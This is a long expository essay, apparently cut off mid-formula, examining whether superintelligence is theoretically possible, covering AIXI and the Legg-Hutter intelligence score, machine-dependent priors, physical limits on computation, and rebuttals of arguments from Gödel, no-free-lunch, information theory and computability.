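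The score rewards sensible choices over lucky ones. In one example, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and whoever answers yes gets the note. After a dozen notes, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it a thirteenth time. Someone who didn't notice the pattern might survive, but would do worse on average across all the simple games that start this way.

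AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but this follows from how the score is defined. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI maximises average reward under certain weights, and the score is average reward under the same weights. The proof that AIXI scores highest is valid, but it doesn't show how much higher AIXI scores than humans.

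The result also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and that every environment is computable and lies outside the agent. Someone must choose a rule for comparing early rewards with late ones and the universal machine that sets the weights. Even then, as Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI gets the highest average reward across environments, not the highest reward in each one.

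A human score cannot be higher than AIXI's, and it is strictly lower, because someone who behaved the same way but could also predict the encrypted bits would score higher. But an environment with a complexity of 2,000 bits has a weight of $2^{-2000}$, so this improvement is tiny. Legg and Hutter think people should do well in extremely simple environments, which have most of the weight, and say that nobody knows what the human score is. The proof therefore allows the gap between AIXI and people to be negligible, but superintelligence requires a large gap.

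The comparison with people is also unfair to AIXI, which starts with essentially no knowledge of the world. Hutter admits that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about language models. AIXI is a learning method, so a fair contest with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data. A specialised system might still win on a particular set of tests, but AIXI must win once the tests are broad enough.

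### What happens when the machine changes?

The weights in the score depend on the universal machine used to measure complexity. Suppose the only environments are a maze, a card game and a market. On the original machine, their complexities are 2, 4 and 6 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. On a new machine, their complexities are 6, 4 and 2 bits, so the maze and the market swap weights.

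| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Reward in market | Score, original machine | Score, new machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.239 | 0.052 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.289 |

Agent A's original score, for example, is $0.9/4+0.2/16+0.1/64\approx0.239$. A ranks as more intelligent on the original machine, but B is far ahead on the new one, although neither agent has changed. The ranking reversed even though no complexity changed by more than 4 bits, and so no weight changed by more than a factor of 16. A 100-bit interpreter allows weights to change by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

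Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice of machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour.

For any fixed routine that a program can follow, such as doing nothing, it is possible to construct a machine that gives a high weight to a hostile world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the routine, but never pays any reward again once the agent departs from it. If the hostile world has ten times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together, AIXI expects at most 1/11 of the maximum reward, about 0.09, for departing. It will therefore stick to the routine as long as it expects the routine to earn more than 0.1 of the maximum.

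AIXI never discovers its mistake, because the hostile world looks exactly like an ordinary one to an agent that follows the routine. In a task that rewards correct predictions, AIXI might stick to a routine that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right.

Solomonoff induction doesn't have this weakness, because a predictor receives the next bit whatever it predicts. A bad choice of machine adds a limited number of mistakes. But AIXI's actions determine what it observes, and it may never take the action that would correct its beliefs. The theorem about prediction is therefore much better evidence that above-human performance is possible than AIXI's top score is.

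Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built on one machine can score almost as low as possible when another machine sets the weights. They also conclude that for any policy a program can carry out, there is a machine on which it scores almost as well as the best possible agent. If a program could reproduce a particular person's behaviour, this would apply to that person too. Whether AIXI is far more intelligent than a human would then depend on the choice of machine.

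Pareto optimality might offer a defense of AIXI that doesn't involve weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the toy case, an agent C that earned 0.9 in all three environments would show that A is not Pareto optimal, whichever machine set the weights. Hutter had earlier cited Pareto optimality as one of AIXI's strengths.

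Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose two policies, A and C, first choose different actions at some point. Some computable environment leads both agents to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as A does and none to any other. C does worse than A there. Such an environment exists for every pair of policies that differ, so even an agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal. It also follows that no superintelligence could outperform a person in every computable environment. The usual definitions of superintelligence avoid this problem by counting only tasks that people care about.

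### Can the ideal be defended?

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to define the most natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring short interpreters doesn't work well either, because the machine in the example above needs only 4 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. An ordinary machine can also imitate it with a short interpreter if the routine is simple.

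Another remedy is to add deliberate exploration to AIXI's method, as an agent called BayesExp does. In the long run, BayesExp does as well as the best policy could from the same situation, whichever machine is used. But exploration can be disastrous, because BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. It would still meet the standard if it fell into a trap where its actions no longer made any difference, so long-run guarantees of this kind are a poor substitute for intelligence.

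Genewein and colleagues defend the score as a guide. They say they use it to understand what happens as the range of tasks gets wider, rather than literally. If "all computable tasks" is too wide, they suggest giving more weight to tasks of present and future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would destroy many of AIXI's guarantees, but changing the weights would not. This is reasonable, but the weights then depend on a judgement about what people care about, which information theory cannot supply.

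They also admit that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much interesting data as possible. More data brings different machines' predictions closer together, but it cannot rule out the hostile world, which would produce exactly the same data until the agent breaks its routine. An agent must either give such possibilities a low weight from the start or risk testing them.

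### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI also assumes that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses its actions, but a real agent runs on a physical machine that someone could damage or switch off. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is never inside the game.

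AIXI considers only computable environments, but no program can compute AIXI itself. Its hypotheses therefore don't include any world that contains it or another AIXI.

The simplest repair is to use ordinary Solomonoff induction on the whole history, so that the agent predicts its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter found that this can fail even when each reward simply copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never settles on this rule, although a person would spot it at once. This happens because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next bits add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 fixes the problem for every environment without randomness. The failure also requires an especially difficult sequence of actions, which the agent might never choose.

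*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with beliefs about whole universes that contain both the agent and everyone else. To make this consistent, the paper uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. When any definite answer would make itself false, the device answers at random. The agent's hypotheses can then include the true universe, and these agents can learn to predict one another correctly.

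Suppose two identical agents must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory recommends defecting. The agents in this theory may cooperate instead, because each can treat its own choice as evidence about what its twin will choose.

The newer theory removes AIXI's assumption that the agent stands outside the world. It keeps the preference for simple programs, so someone still has to choose the machine used to measure simplicity. Its agents also still have unlimited computing power. AIXI has a more serious problem. If the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true, no physical object can behave exactly as AIXI does in every situation, because a computer could simulate the object but not AIXI.

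## Could a physical machine come close to the ideal?

No machine can match AIXI exactly, but one that came reasonably close might still be far better than people. How close a machine can get depends on the physical world, and a mathematical object can exist without any machine that embodies it.

A perfect table for the board game Go would list the best move in every legal position. Such a table exists mathematically because the number of positions is finite. But there are about $10^{170}$ legal positions and only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, so each atom would have to store about $10^{90}$ entries. Under rules that forbid repeating an earlier position, the best move can also depend on which positions came before, which makes the table even larger.

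Chess is less hopeless because it has about $10^{45}$ legal positions, and the Earth alone has about $10^{50}$ atoms. Hutter (2012) suggests in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the universe may contain enough matter for a perfect chess player but probably not for a perfect Go player. He adds that it is easy to invent a game too hard for any machine in the accessible universe, even one made from all the available matter and as powerful as physics allows.

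A perfect Go player wouldn't need a table listing the right move for every position. Its own moves would keep most positions from arising, and an undiscovered rule might generate the right moves without a table. Superhuman play needs much less, since programs that beat every human at Go are far from perfect and fit on ordinary computers.

### A table that always gives the right answer

People have used imaginary tables of this kind to argue about superintelligence too. One argument, debated online in 2024, tries to prove that a superintelligence could be "aligned", meaning roughly that it would do what is good for people. It doesn't construct anything:

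1. A machine can bring about only a finite number of different outcomes, and at least one of them is the best.
2. Some finite table lists the actions that lead to the best outcome, whatever the machine observes along the way.
3. Some electronic circuit carries out any given finite table.
4. A program that achieves the best possible outcome is a superintelligence.
5. Therefore an aligned superintelligence is possible.

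Critics objected to line 4, which builds the conclusion into the definition. If the best outcome required a machine that does nothing, every row of the table would be "do nothing", and the machine would still count as a superintelligence under line 4. In the same way, someone could "prove" that any political ideology can govern well by giving its name to whatever government gets the best results. People who doubt that a superintelligence can be aligned are talking about a system much cleverer than humans, so a proof has to show that such a system can also be good for people.

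A more careful table avoids this objection. For any finite set of exam questions with a fixed marking scheme, the table can list the best possible answer to each. No person can score higher, and anyone who makes a mistake scores lower. This is a sound proof of logical possibility for that exam, but it doesn't help anyone build anything. If a question can be up to 1,000 bits long (about 140 characters of text), the table needs around $10^{301}$ rows.

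Going from tables to machines also raises a counting problem. If a machine can be in $N$ different states, there are $2^N$ ways to assign a yes or a no to each state, which is eight for three states and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Since $2^N$ is always larger than $N$, there are more such tables than states to embody them, so some tables have no physical counterpart. The defender of the 2024 argument replied that the table only has to exist as a mathematical function. That is fair, but the argument then no longer supports any conclusion about machines.

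### Could anyone find the right program?

A superintelligence that fits in the universe has to be much more compact than a table. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015), in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in Turing's Library"), accepts that a suitable program exists but doubts that people will come across it. He imagines a library that contains every possible computer program. If thinking is a kind of computation, one of these programs answers every question exactly as Einstein would have. He argues that another must be far better than any human brain, because otherwise evolution on one planet would already have produced nearly the best problem-solver that logic allows, an assumption he finds unlikely and a little smug.

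Trying every volume in turn won't find it. In the programming language Lisp, a program that prints "Hello, world!" is 23 characters long. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are $128^{23}$ texts of that length, or about $3\times10^{48}$. A computer that had checked a billion texts a second since the Big Bang would still be working on the 13-character texts. A million such computers would get less than three characters further, because each extra character multiplies the work by 128.

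Husfeldt admits that better ways of searching must exist, since evolution led to the human brain, but he doubts that people know how to recognise or follow such a path. For many simple-looking problems, nobody has found anything better than trying every possibility, despite decades of research. Computer scientists express this difficulty in conjectures such as "P is not NP", which implies that some problems have no fast method of solution even though a computer can quickly check a proposed answer.

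Husfeldt also cites the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the number of steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. A refutation would weaken Husfeldt's case only slightly. A method that took $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps for $n$ variables would refute the hypothesis but still need $2^{100}$ steps for a puzzle with 10,000 variables.

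The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, agrees that exhaustive search is hopeless and that P probably does not equal NP. But he doesn't think this has much bearing on finding a superintelligent program, because the library has structure. If it had none, nobody could write useful software. Häggström grants that Husfeldt never claims otherwise, and contrasts him with the intelligent-design advocate William Dembski, who argued against evolution by assuming that the space of possible organisms has no structure for natural selection to follow.

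A small amount of structure can make a search much shorter. Suppose that after each guess at the 23-character program, someone says how many characters are correct. A searcher can then work out one character at a time, with at most $128\times23=2{,}944$ guesses instead of $3\times10^{48}$. Programming gives much vaguer feedback, but programmers can at least tell that one version works better than another. They can also redesign a whole program at once, while evolution is limited to small changes.

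Häggström takes evolution's success as encouragement. This is weak evidence because everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where evolution's search succeeded. The success of programmers is better evidence. In 2015 Husfeldt called machine learning an unlikely path to superintelligence, but it has since produced all the leading AI systems, so the library evidently has more structure than he expected. The helpful structure may still run out somewhere above today's systems. Husfeldt himself was not certain, and wrote that he was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he couldn't even define.

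Copying a brain would avoid much of the search, and Häggström sees no reason why the work should grow exponentially with the size of the brain. In the discussion below Häggström's post, Husfeldt tried assuming that it grows with the square of the number of neurons. With a billion neurons and 100 updates a second, that comes to $10^{20}$ operations a second, the work of 100 billion ordinary computers. But a reader pointed out that each neuron has only about a thousand connections. Counting connections instead of all possible pairs reduces this to 100,000 computers. Both figures are based on a very simple model of a neuron, and a human brain has nearly 100 times as many neurons.

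### How expensive is an approximate AIXI?

Another approach is to start from AIXI and cut it down until a computer can run it. Hutter's version AIXI*tl* considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per move. It runs all the eligible ones before each move and follows the one that expects the most reward, after excluding any that it can't prove to be free of overoptimism. This takes roughly

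$$t\times2^{l}\ \text{steps per move}.$$

With $l=100$ and $t=1{,}000$, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40 million years for each move, and each additional bit in $l$ would double that time. Yet 100 bits is too short even for the "Hello, world!" program, which takes 161 bits at seven bits per character.

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a cleverer approximation, which replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of statistical models, and complete planning with random sampling of possible futures. Without being told the rules, their agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze, but these are all tiny problems.

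Genewein and colleagues suggest that today's AI developers may be approximating the ideal by a different route. Developers train a language model to minimize its total prediction error over a vast amount of text, and Solomonoff induction also keeps this error low. On this view, a larger model trained on more varied data better approximates the universal predictor, and adding planning brings it closer to AIXI. They consider the argument incomplete and note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the method could keep improving in principle, and leaves open how much computing each improvement would take.

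It is also hard to say how much getting closer to AIXI would matter. Hutter considers a chess world where perfect play has an intelligence of $I=1$. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 is a tiny step on that scale, but intelligence could equally well be measured as $1/(1-I)$, which would go from 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the first scale more natural, but notes that a tiny advantage can decide a competition, as a fraction of a second decides a race. He doubts that people are already close to the top of the Legg-Hutter scale, but says he can't rule it out.

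### Legg's theorems on prediction

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no program has the generality of Solomonoff induction, which rules out an efficient one that would make all this computation unnecessary. The result holds even for predictors with unlimited time and memory, as long as they always give an answer. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

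Making each bit the opposite of the guess defeats every computable predictor, just as it defeats a person, and the resulting sequence is itself computable. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat is wrong about every bit of 101010…, even though the pattern is easy to learn. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no program can carry it out. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) therefore see no hope for an implementable algorithm that could learn any computable data.

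Legg then looked at an easier task, learning every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most $n$ bits. A program can do this if it has a number $h$ built in, the number of programs up to $n$ bits long that print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs up to $n$ bits long side by side until $h$ of them have printed a bit at that position. It then copies that bit from one whose earlier output matches the data.

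Suppose there are only three programs. One prints 000…, another prints 0101…, and the third prints 01 and then gets stuck, so $h$ is 2. The predictor waits until two programs have printed a third bit, then guesses. Without $h$, it might wait for the stuck program forever.

It takes about $n$ bits to write down $h$, and Legg proved that no much simpler predictor can do the job. The sequence that always defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself, since reversing each guess takes only a short extra instruction. A predictor that learns everything up to $n$ bits must therefore have about $n$ bits of complexity itself. If $p_n$ is the simplest such predictor, then

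$$n-c\;\le\;K(p_n)\;\le\;n+2\log_2 n+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the universal machine.

This rules out a short, elegant program that can learn nearly everything, but it isn't much of an obstacle to superintelligence. Engineers can build long programs, and the same theorem applies to people if a program could reproduce their guesses. The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to produce, with some exceptions allowed at the start. By the 300th bit, the limit is about $10^{90}$ steps, far more than any real computer could perform.

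The simple predictor is also far too slow to use. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, for a total of about $4^{n+1}$ steps. After 50 bits, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 160,000 years to predict the next bit.

Legg's last theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. Suppose a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, proves only true statements and can prove that some particular program learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits. A search program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first such proof, and print the predictor it describes. If the search program were 1,000 bits long, it would be a 1,000-bit description of that predictor. But a predictor this powerful has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, so there can be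 no such proof. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, such proofs become impossible when the complexity of the sequences to be learned reaches around 1,000 bits.

The powerful predictors still exist. For any $n$, a programmer could write one candidate for each possible value of $h$, from 0 up to $2^{n+1}$. Legg's construction guarantees that at least one candidate works, but once $n$ is large enough, no one can prove in the system that any particular candidate does.

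Many useful claims about a program don't need this kind of certificate. For example, people can count correct diagnoses to find out whether a system diagnosed last year's patients more accurately than the best doctors did. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and AI developers already work largely by training systems and testing them.

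### How much computing does physics allow?

Physics limits how much computing any machine can do, whatever program it runs. Genewein and colleagues list several such limits, including Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ releases at least $kT\ln2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which would pay for

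$$\frac{20}{3\times10^{-21}}\approx7\times10^{21}\ \text{bit erasures per second}.$$

Hutter cites estimates that the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations a second. An operation on a conventional chip erases many bits. If each operation erases 1,000, a computer at Landauer's limit using as much power as the brain could perform about $7\times10^{18}$ operations a second, or 700 to 7,000 times as many as the brain. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how many operations it takes to do what a brain does.

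A machine can also use more power than a brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so it could match the raw computing of 50 brains even if its chips were a million times less efficient than a brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, so a computer that erased very little could in theory use even less energy.

The other two limits are much further away. Bremermann's limit allows a kilogram of matter to process about $10^{50}$ bits a second, assuming all its mass is available as energy for computing. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a given space with a given energy. For an object with the mass and size of a brain, it is about $2.5\times10^{42}$ bits. The brain has around $10^{14}$ connections between neurons, so each would have to store more than $10^{28}$ bits to reach the bound. Nobody knows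 how to build a computer near either limit, and black holes are the only objects known to reach the Bekenstein bound.

Such extreme bounds are more useful for showing that something is impossible. If all the ordinary matter in the observable universe stored information at the Bekenstein bound, it could hold about $10^{123}$ bits, which is too few for the full Go table.

As far as current physics can prove anything, it proves that the brain is nowhere near the maximum for raw computing. If engineers had a program that thought like a person, they could probably run it faster or run more copies without reaching a physical limit. But more computing doesn't guarantee better thinking. In Go, for example, a typical position has about 250 legal moves. A brain-sized computer at Bremermann's limit would be about $10^{34}$ times as powerful as a brain, but if it searched every line of play, it could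 look only about 14 moves further ahead in a game that often lasts more than 200.

Better methods achieve far more with the same computing power, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most breakthroughs to more efficient search. But Hutter warns that many AI methods stop improving on realistic learning problems no matter how much computing power they get. The physical limits don't determine whether any program could turn thousands of times the brain's computing power into much better medicine or mathematics.

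Fast progress doesn't show how far away the ceiling is, either. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and expects that something will eventually stop even explosive growth. A standard equation for growth that levels off is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA\left(1-\frac{A}{C}\right),$$

where $A$ is capability, $C$ is the ceiling and $k$ is now a growth rate. When capability is at 1 percent of the ceiling, it grows 99 percent as fast as it would with no ceiling at all. At 10 percent, it still grows 90 percent as fast. Researchers who measured the growth rate could easily miss the slowdown until they were quite close to the ceiling, which might be just above the human level or, as Ord points out, many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

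## Has superintelligence been proved impossible?

Physics allows machines with far more computing power than a brain, so a proof that superintelligence is impossible has to rest on something else. Writers have tried logic, statistics, information theory and the theory of computation. The theorems they use are mostly correct, and the mistake is usually in applying them to minds. An argument must be wrong if it would also rule out human intelligence, and this test catches many of the errors.

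Legg's theorems limit what anyone can prove about powerful predictors, but they don't rule such predictors out. Landgrebe and Smith's case against modelling the brain shows at most, as Rapaport puts it, that the task is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no machine can match a human mathematician. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), which supports his argument, calls it the most mathematically rigorous case against the view that the mind is a computer.

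The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let $S$ be a formal system whose axioms and rules a program can apply. If $S$ covers elementary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in $S$. Gödel showed how to construct one, usually written $G_S$, which is true exactly when $S$ does not prove it. If $S$ proved $G_S$, then $S$ could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict $G_S$. A consistent $S$ therefore never proves $G_S$, so $G_S$ is true.

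Lucas then treats a computer that proves theorems as a formal system. A mathematician can follow the reasoning above and see that $G_S$ is true, but the computer cannot prove it. The same argument applies to any other computer, so Lucas concludes that the human mind is not a computer. Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books and used it to support his proposal that the brain relies on physics no computer can reproduce.

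But the mathematician has shown only that

$$\text{if } S \text{ is consistent, then } G_S \text{ is true},$$

and any reasonably strong $S$ can prove that too. To get rid of the "if", the mathematician has to know that $S$ is consistent. That may be easy for a small system that somebody designed. Lucas needs it for a system that reproduces everything he himself could ever prove, so he would have to know that his own mathematical reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

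Nobody knows this about any person. The logician Gottlob Frege tried to base arithmetic on axioms he thought were truths of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he is consistent, he never asserts it, so the sentence is true, and anyone else can assert it without contradiction. A simple computer program could do so too, but that wouldn't make it more intelligent than Lucas.

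Even if the argument worked, it would show only that no computer can reproduce human mathematical insight. It wouldn't apply to a genetically altered brain, or to a machine that used whatever special physics the brain uses. A computer might still be far better than people at medicine, engineering and most of mathematics, since none of these requires anyone to recognise the Gödel sentence of their own mind. Walsh points out that no improvement in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy replies, along similar lines, that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve those problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

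### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose a learner sees the correct yes-or-no answers to some questions and has to predict the rest. The no-free-lunch theorems show that if we average over every possible set of answers, giving each the same weight, all learning methods do equally well.

Suppose a disease depends in some unknown way on three symptoms, each present or absent. There are eight combinations, and a doctor has seen six of them. For the other two, the correct diagnoses could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever the doctor predicts, both predictions are right under one of these four possibilities, exactly one is right under two of them, and both are wrong under the last. Averaged over the four possibilities, the doctor gets one prediction out of two right, whether they studied the first six cases carefully or ignored them.

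*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that there is no general learning independent of a particular mix of tasks, because a method that does well on some tasks must do badly on others. That is correct, but the theorem's average is almost entirely over worlds where diseases strike without any pattern. With 20 symptoms instead of three, there are about a million combinations of symptoms and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible rules for who has the disease. Fewer than one in $10^{300}$ of these rules can be described in even 1,000 fewer bits than it takes to list all million answers.

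In those worlds, people learn no better than dogs, and their predictions are no better than coin tosses. If the theorem ruled out machines smarter than people, it would also rule out people being smarter than dogs. Good learners do worse than chance only in worlds where the past is systematically misleading, for example where a berry that has poisoned everyone so far is the safest one to eat next.

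The real world has regularities, and a mind that finds more of them does better. The theorems rule out a machine that learns every conceivable task better than any other learner, but superintelligence only has to be better at tasks people care about.

### Can a machine get out more than people put in?

Some writers think a machine could never design a smarter one because processing data doesn't create information. Eric Holloway bases this on a theorem called the data processing inequality in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*

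The mutual information $I(T;D)$ is the number of bits of uncertainty about a truth $T$ that some data $D$ removes on average. Suppose a program computes its output $M$ from $D$, with no other access to $T$. Then

$$I(T;M)\le I(T;D).$$

For example, if two different number plates would produce exactly the same blurred photograph, no software can work out from the photograph which plate the car had.

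Holloway argues that AI is a form of processing, so it can lose information in its data but cannot add any. He says AI therefore needs ever more data, and ever faster processors to handle it. Processors are approaching physical limits, so he concludes that "unlimited self-improving AI is impossible". This is true if "unlimited" means without any limit, but a machine could be much smarter than people and still be limited.

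The inequality also does not account for how hard it is to extract the information. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit prime numbers and publishes the product, the product determines both primes. By the inequality's measure, the product contains all the information about the primes and a program that finds them adds none, even though nobody could find them without such a program.

Self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself, works by making this kind of hidden information usable. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program given only the rules starts by playing both sides at random. It soon learns that a player facing one or two counters can win immediately. A player facing three has to leave one or two, so three is a losing position. Four and five are then winning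 positions, because the player can leave three, and six is a losing one. Eventually the program plays perfectly, leaving a multiple of three whenever it can.

Nobody gave the program any examples of good play. The rules already determined the best moves, so in the technical sense there was no uncertainty about them. Both sides of the inequality are zero, and it places no limit on how much the program can improve.

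The chess program AlphaZero learned in a similar way. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then looks several moves ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's top-ranked one. Training the network to match the moves chosen by the search and to predict the results of its games improves the network, which in turn improves the next search. AlphaZero started from the rules and random play, and eventually beat the version of Stockfish its developers tested it against.

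The inequality matters more in medicine than in chess, because a computer can play out a chess game exactly, but nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body. If the existing data has no bearing on whether a drug works, analysing it won't settle the question. A machine would have to run experiments, as people do. Genewein and colleagues think AI developers may overcome a shortage of good training data fairly smoothly by using data that AI systems generate in simulations and in the real world.

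Holloway also says that recent progress came mainly from faster processors and more data, while the basic techniques stayed much the same. But many small improvements to those techniques have added up. According to Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier by about a factor of three every year. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years, even without better chips.

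### Schlereth's entropy argument

In a series of papers, Max Schlereth claims to prove that AGI is impossible, which would also rule out superintelligence in a computer. Schlereth (2025) bases the case on the mathematics of computability, entropy and Kolmogorov complexity.

The entropy argument is called IOpenER, short for "Information Opens, Entropy Rises". Entropy measures average uncertainty in bits:

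$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, Schlereth claims that for some problems extra information increases uncertainty instead of reducing it, so an algorithm never settles on an answer. In the paper's first example, a wife asks her husband whether she has gained weight. An AI system in his place weighs honesty against her feelings, then considers the history of their relationship, and each factor leads to several more.

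The problems in question have heavy-tailed outcomes, meaning that extreme results are unusually common. *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a post adapted from the first paper in the series, describes them with a probability density proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha\le1$. There is no such distribution over an unlimited range. The total probability would be infinite, since

$$\int_1^\infty x^{-\alpha}\,dx=\infty\quad\text{for }\alpha\le1,$$

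and probabilities have to add up to 1.

Perhaps $\alpha$ was meant to describe how quickly the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $x$ grows. Then the distributions exist and have an infinite mean, but their entropy can still be small. Suppose the outcome is a whole number $n$ with probability $1/(n(n+1))$, so that 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has 1/6 and 3 has 1/12. The chance of getting at least $n$ is $1/n$, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$. The mean is infinite, but the entropy is about 2.95 bits, so someone can identify the outcome with fewer than four well-chosen yes-or-no questions on average. A learner would also soon notice that half of the outcomes are 1.

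Some unusual distributions do have infinite entropy, but even then, information never increases uncertainty on average. A single finding can increase it, as when a test rules out the obvious diagnosis and leaves dozens of rare ones.

Schlereth replies that Shannon's theory assumes a fixed list of possibilities, whereas IOpenER is about cases where the list is unstable. Uncertainty can grow if new possibilities keep appearing, but Schlereth would still have to show that every possible program must keep adding them and can never stop and choose. One reader pointed out in the discussion that ChatGPT does stop and give an answer.

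The central theorem of the series is the Infinite Choice Barrier itself. Let $\pi$ be a program that always gives an answer, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the best answer to problem $x$. The post claims that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a problem with

$$\text{Loss}(\pi(x),\Phi(x))\ge\varepsilon,$$

provided that no program can list all the problems and the measure of loss is not trivial.

The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Being close to optimal on every problem is one such property, and the post infers that no program has it.

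That doesn't follow. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program always answers "yes", but a program that always answers "yes" takes one line to write. The same program is a counterexample to the theorem as stated, because its loss is always zero if "yes" is the best answer to every problem.

A repaired version of the argument might show that every program goes badly wrong on some problem. But people do too, and according to the post, humans who decide such questions "may still be wrong". The argument therefore holds machines, but not humans, to a standard of perfection. In another discussion on frontpage, someone responding to Schlereth's summary of the third paper objected that a general intelligence only needs to match the best human in each field, not find the best solution to every problem.

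The post also argues that a system with a finite set of symbols cannot invent new concepts, so an AI trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at relative time. But Einstein introduced relative time using ordinary German words and algebra. A finite alphabet allows infinitely many sentences, and a new concept can be a new combination of old symbols.

The third paper argues that much of social life is incompressible and that no finite algorithm can learn it. If social life had no patterns to learn, people couldn't learn it either.

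Schlereth lists a machine-checked formal proof among the later work. A proof checker guarantees that the conclusion follows from the proof's definitions and assumptions. It doesn't establish that these describe every possible AI system, which is where the argument fails.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more careful argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI using machine learning. She has perfect data on how people behave and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

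Each piece of data pairs a situation $s$, described in up to $n$ bits, with something a person did in it. The pairs come from a distribution $\mathcal D$. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation $s$. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit, for which

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal D_n}[A(s)\in B_s]\ge\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n).$$

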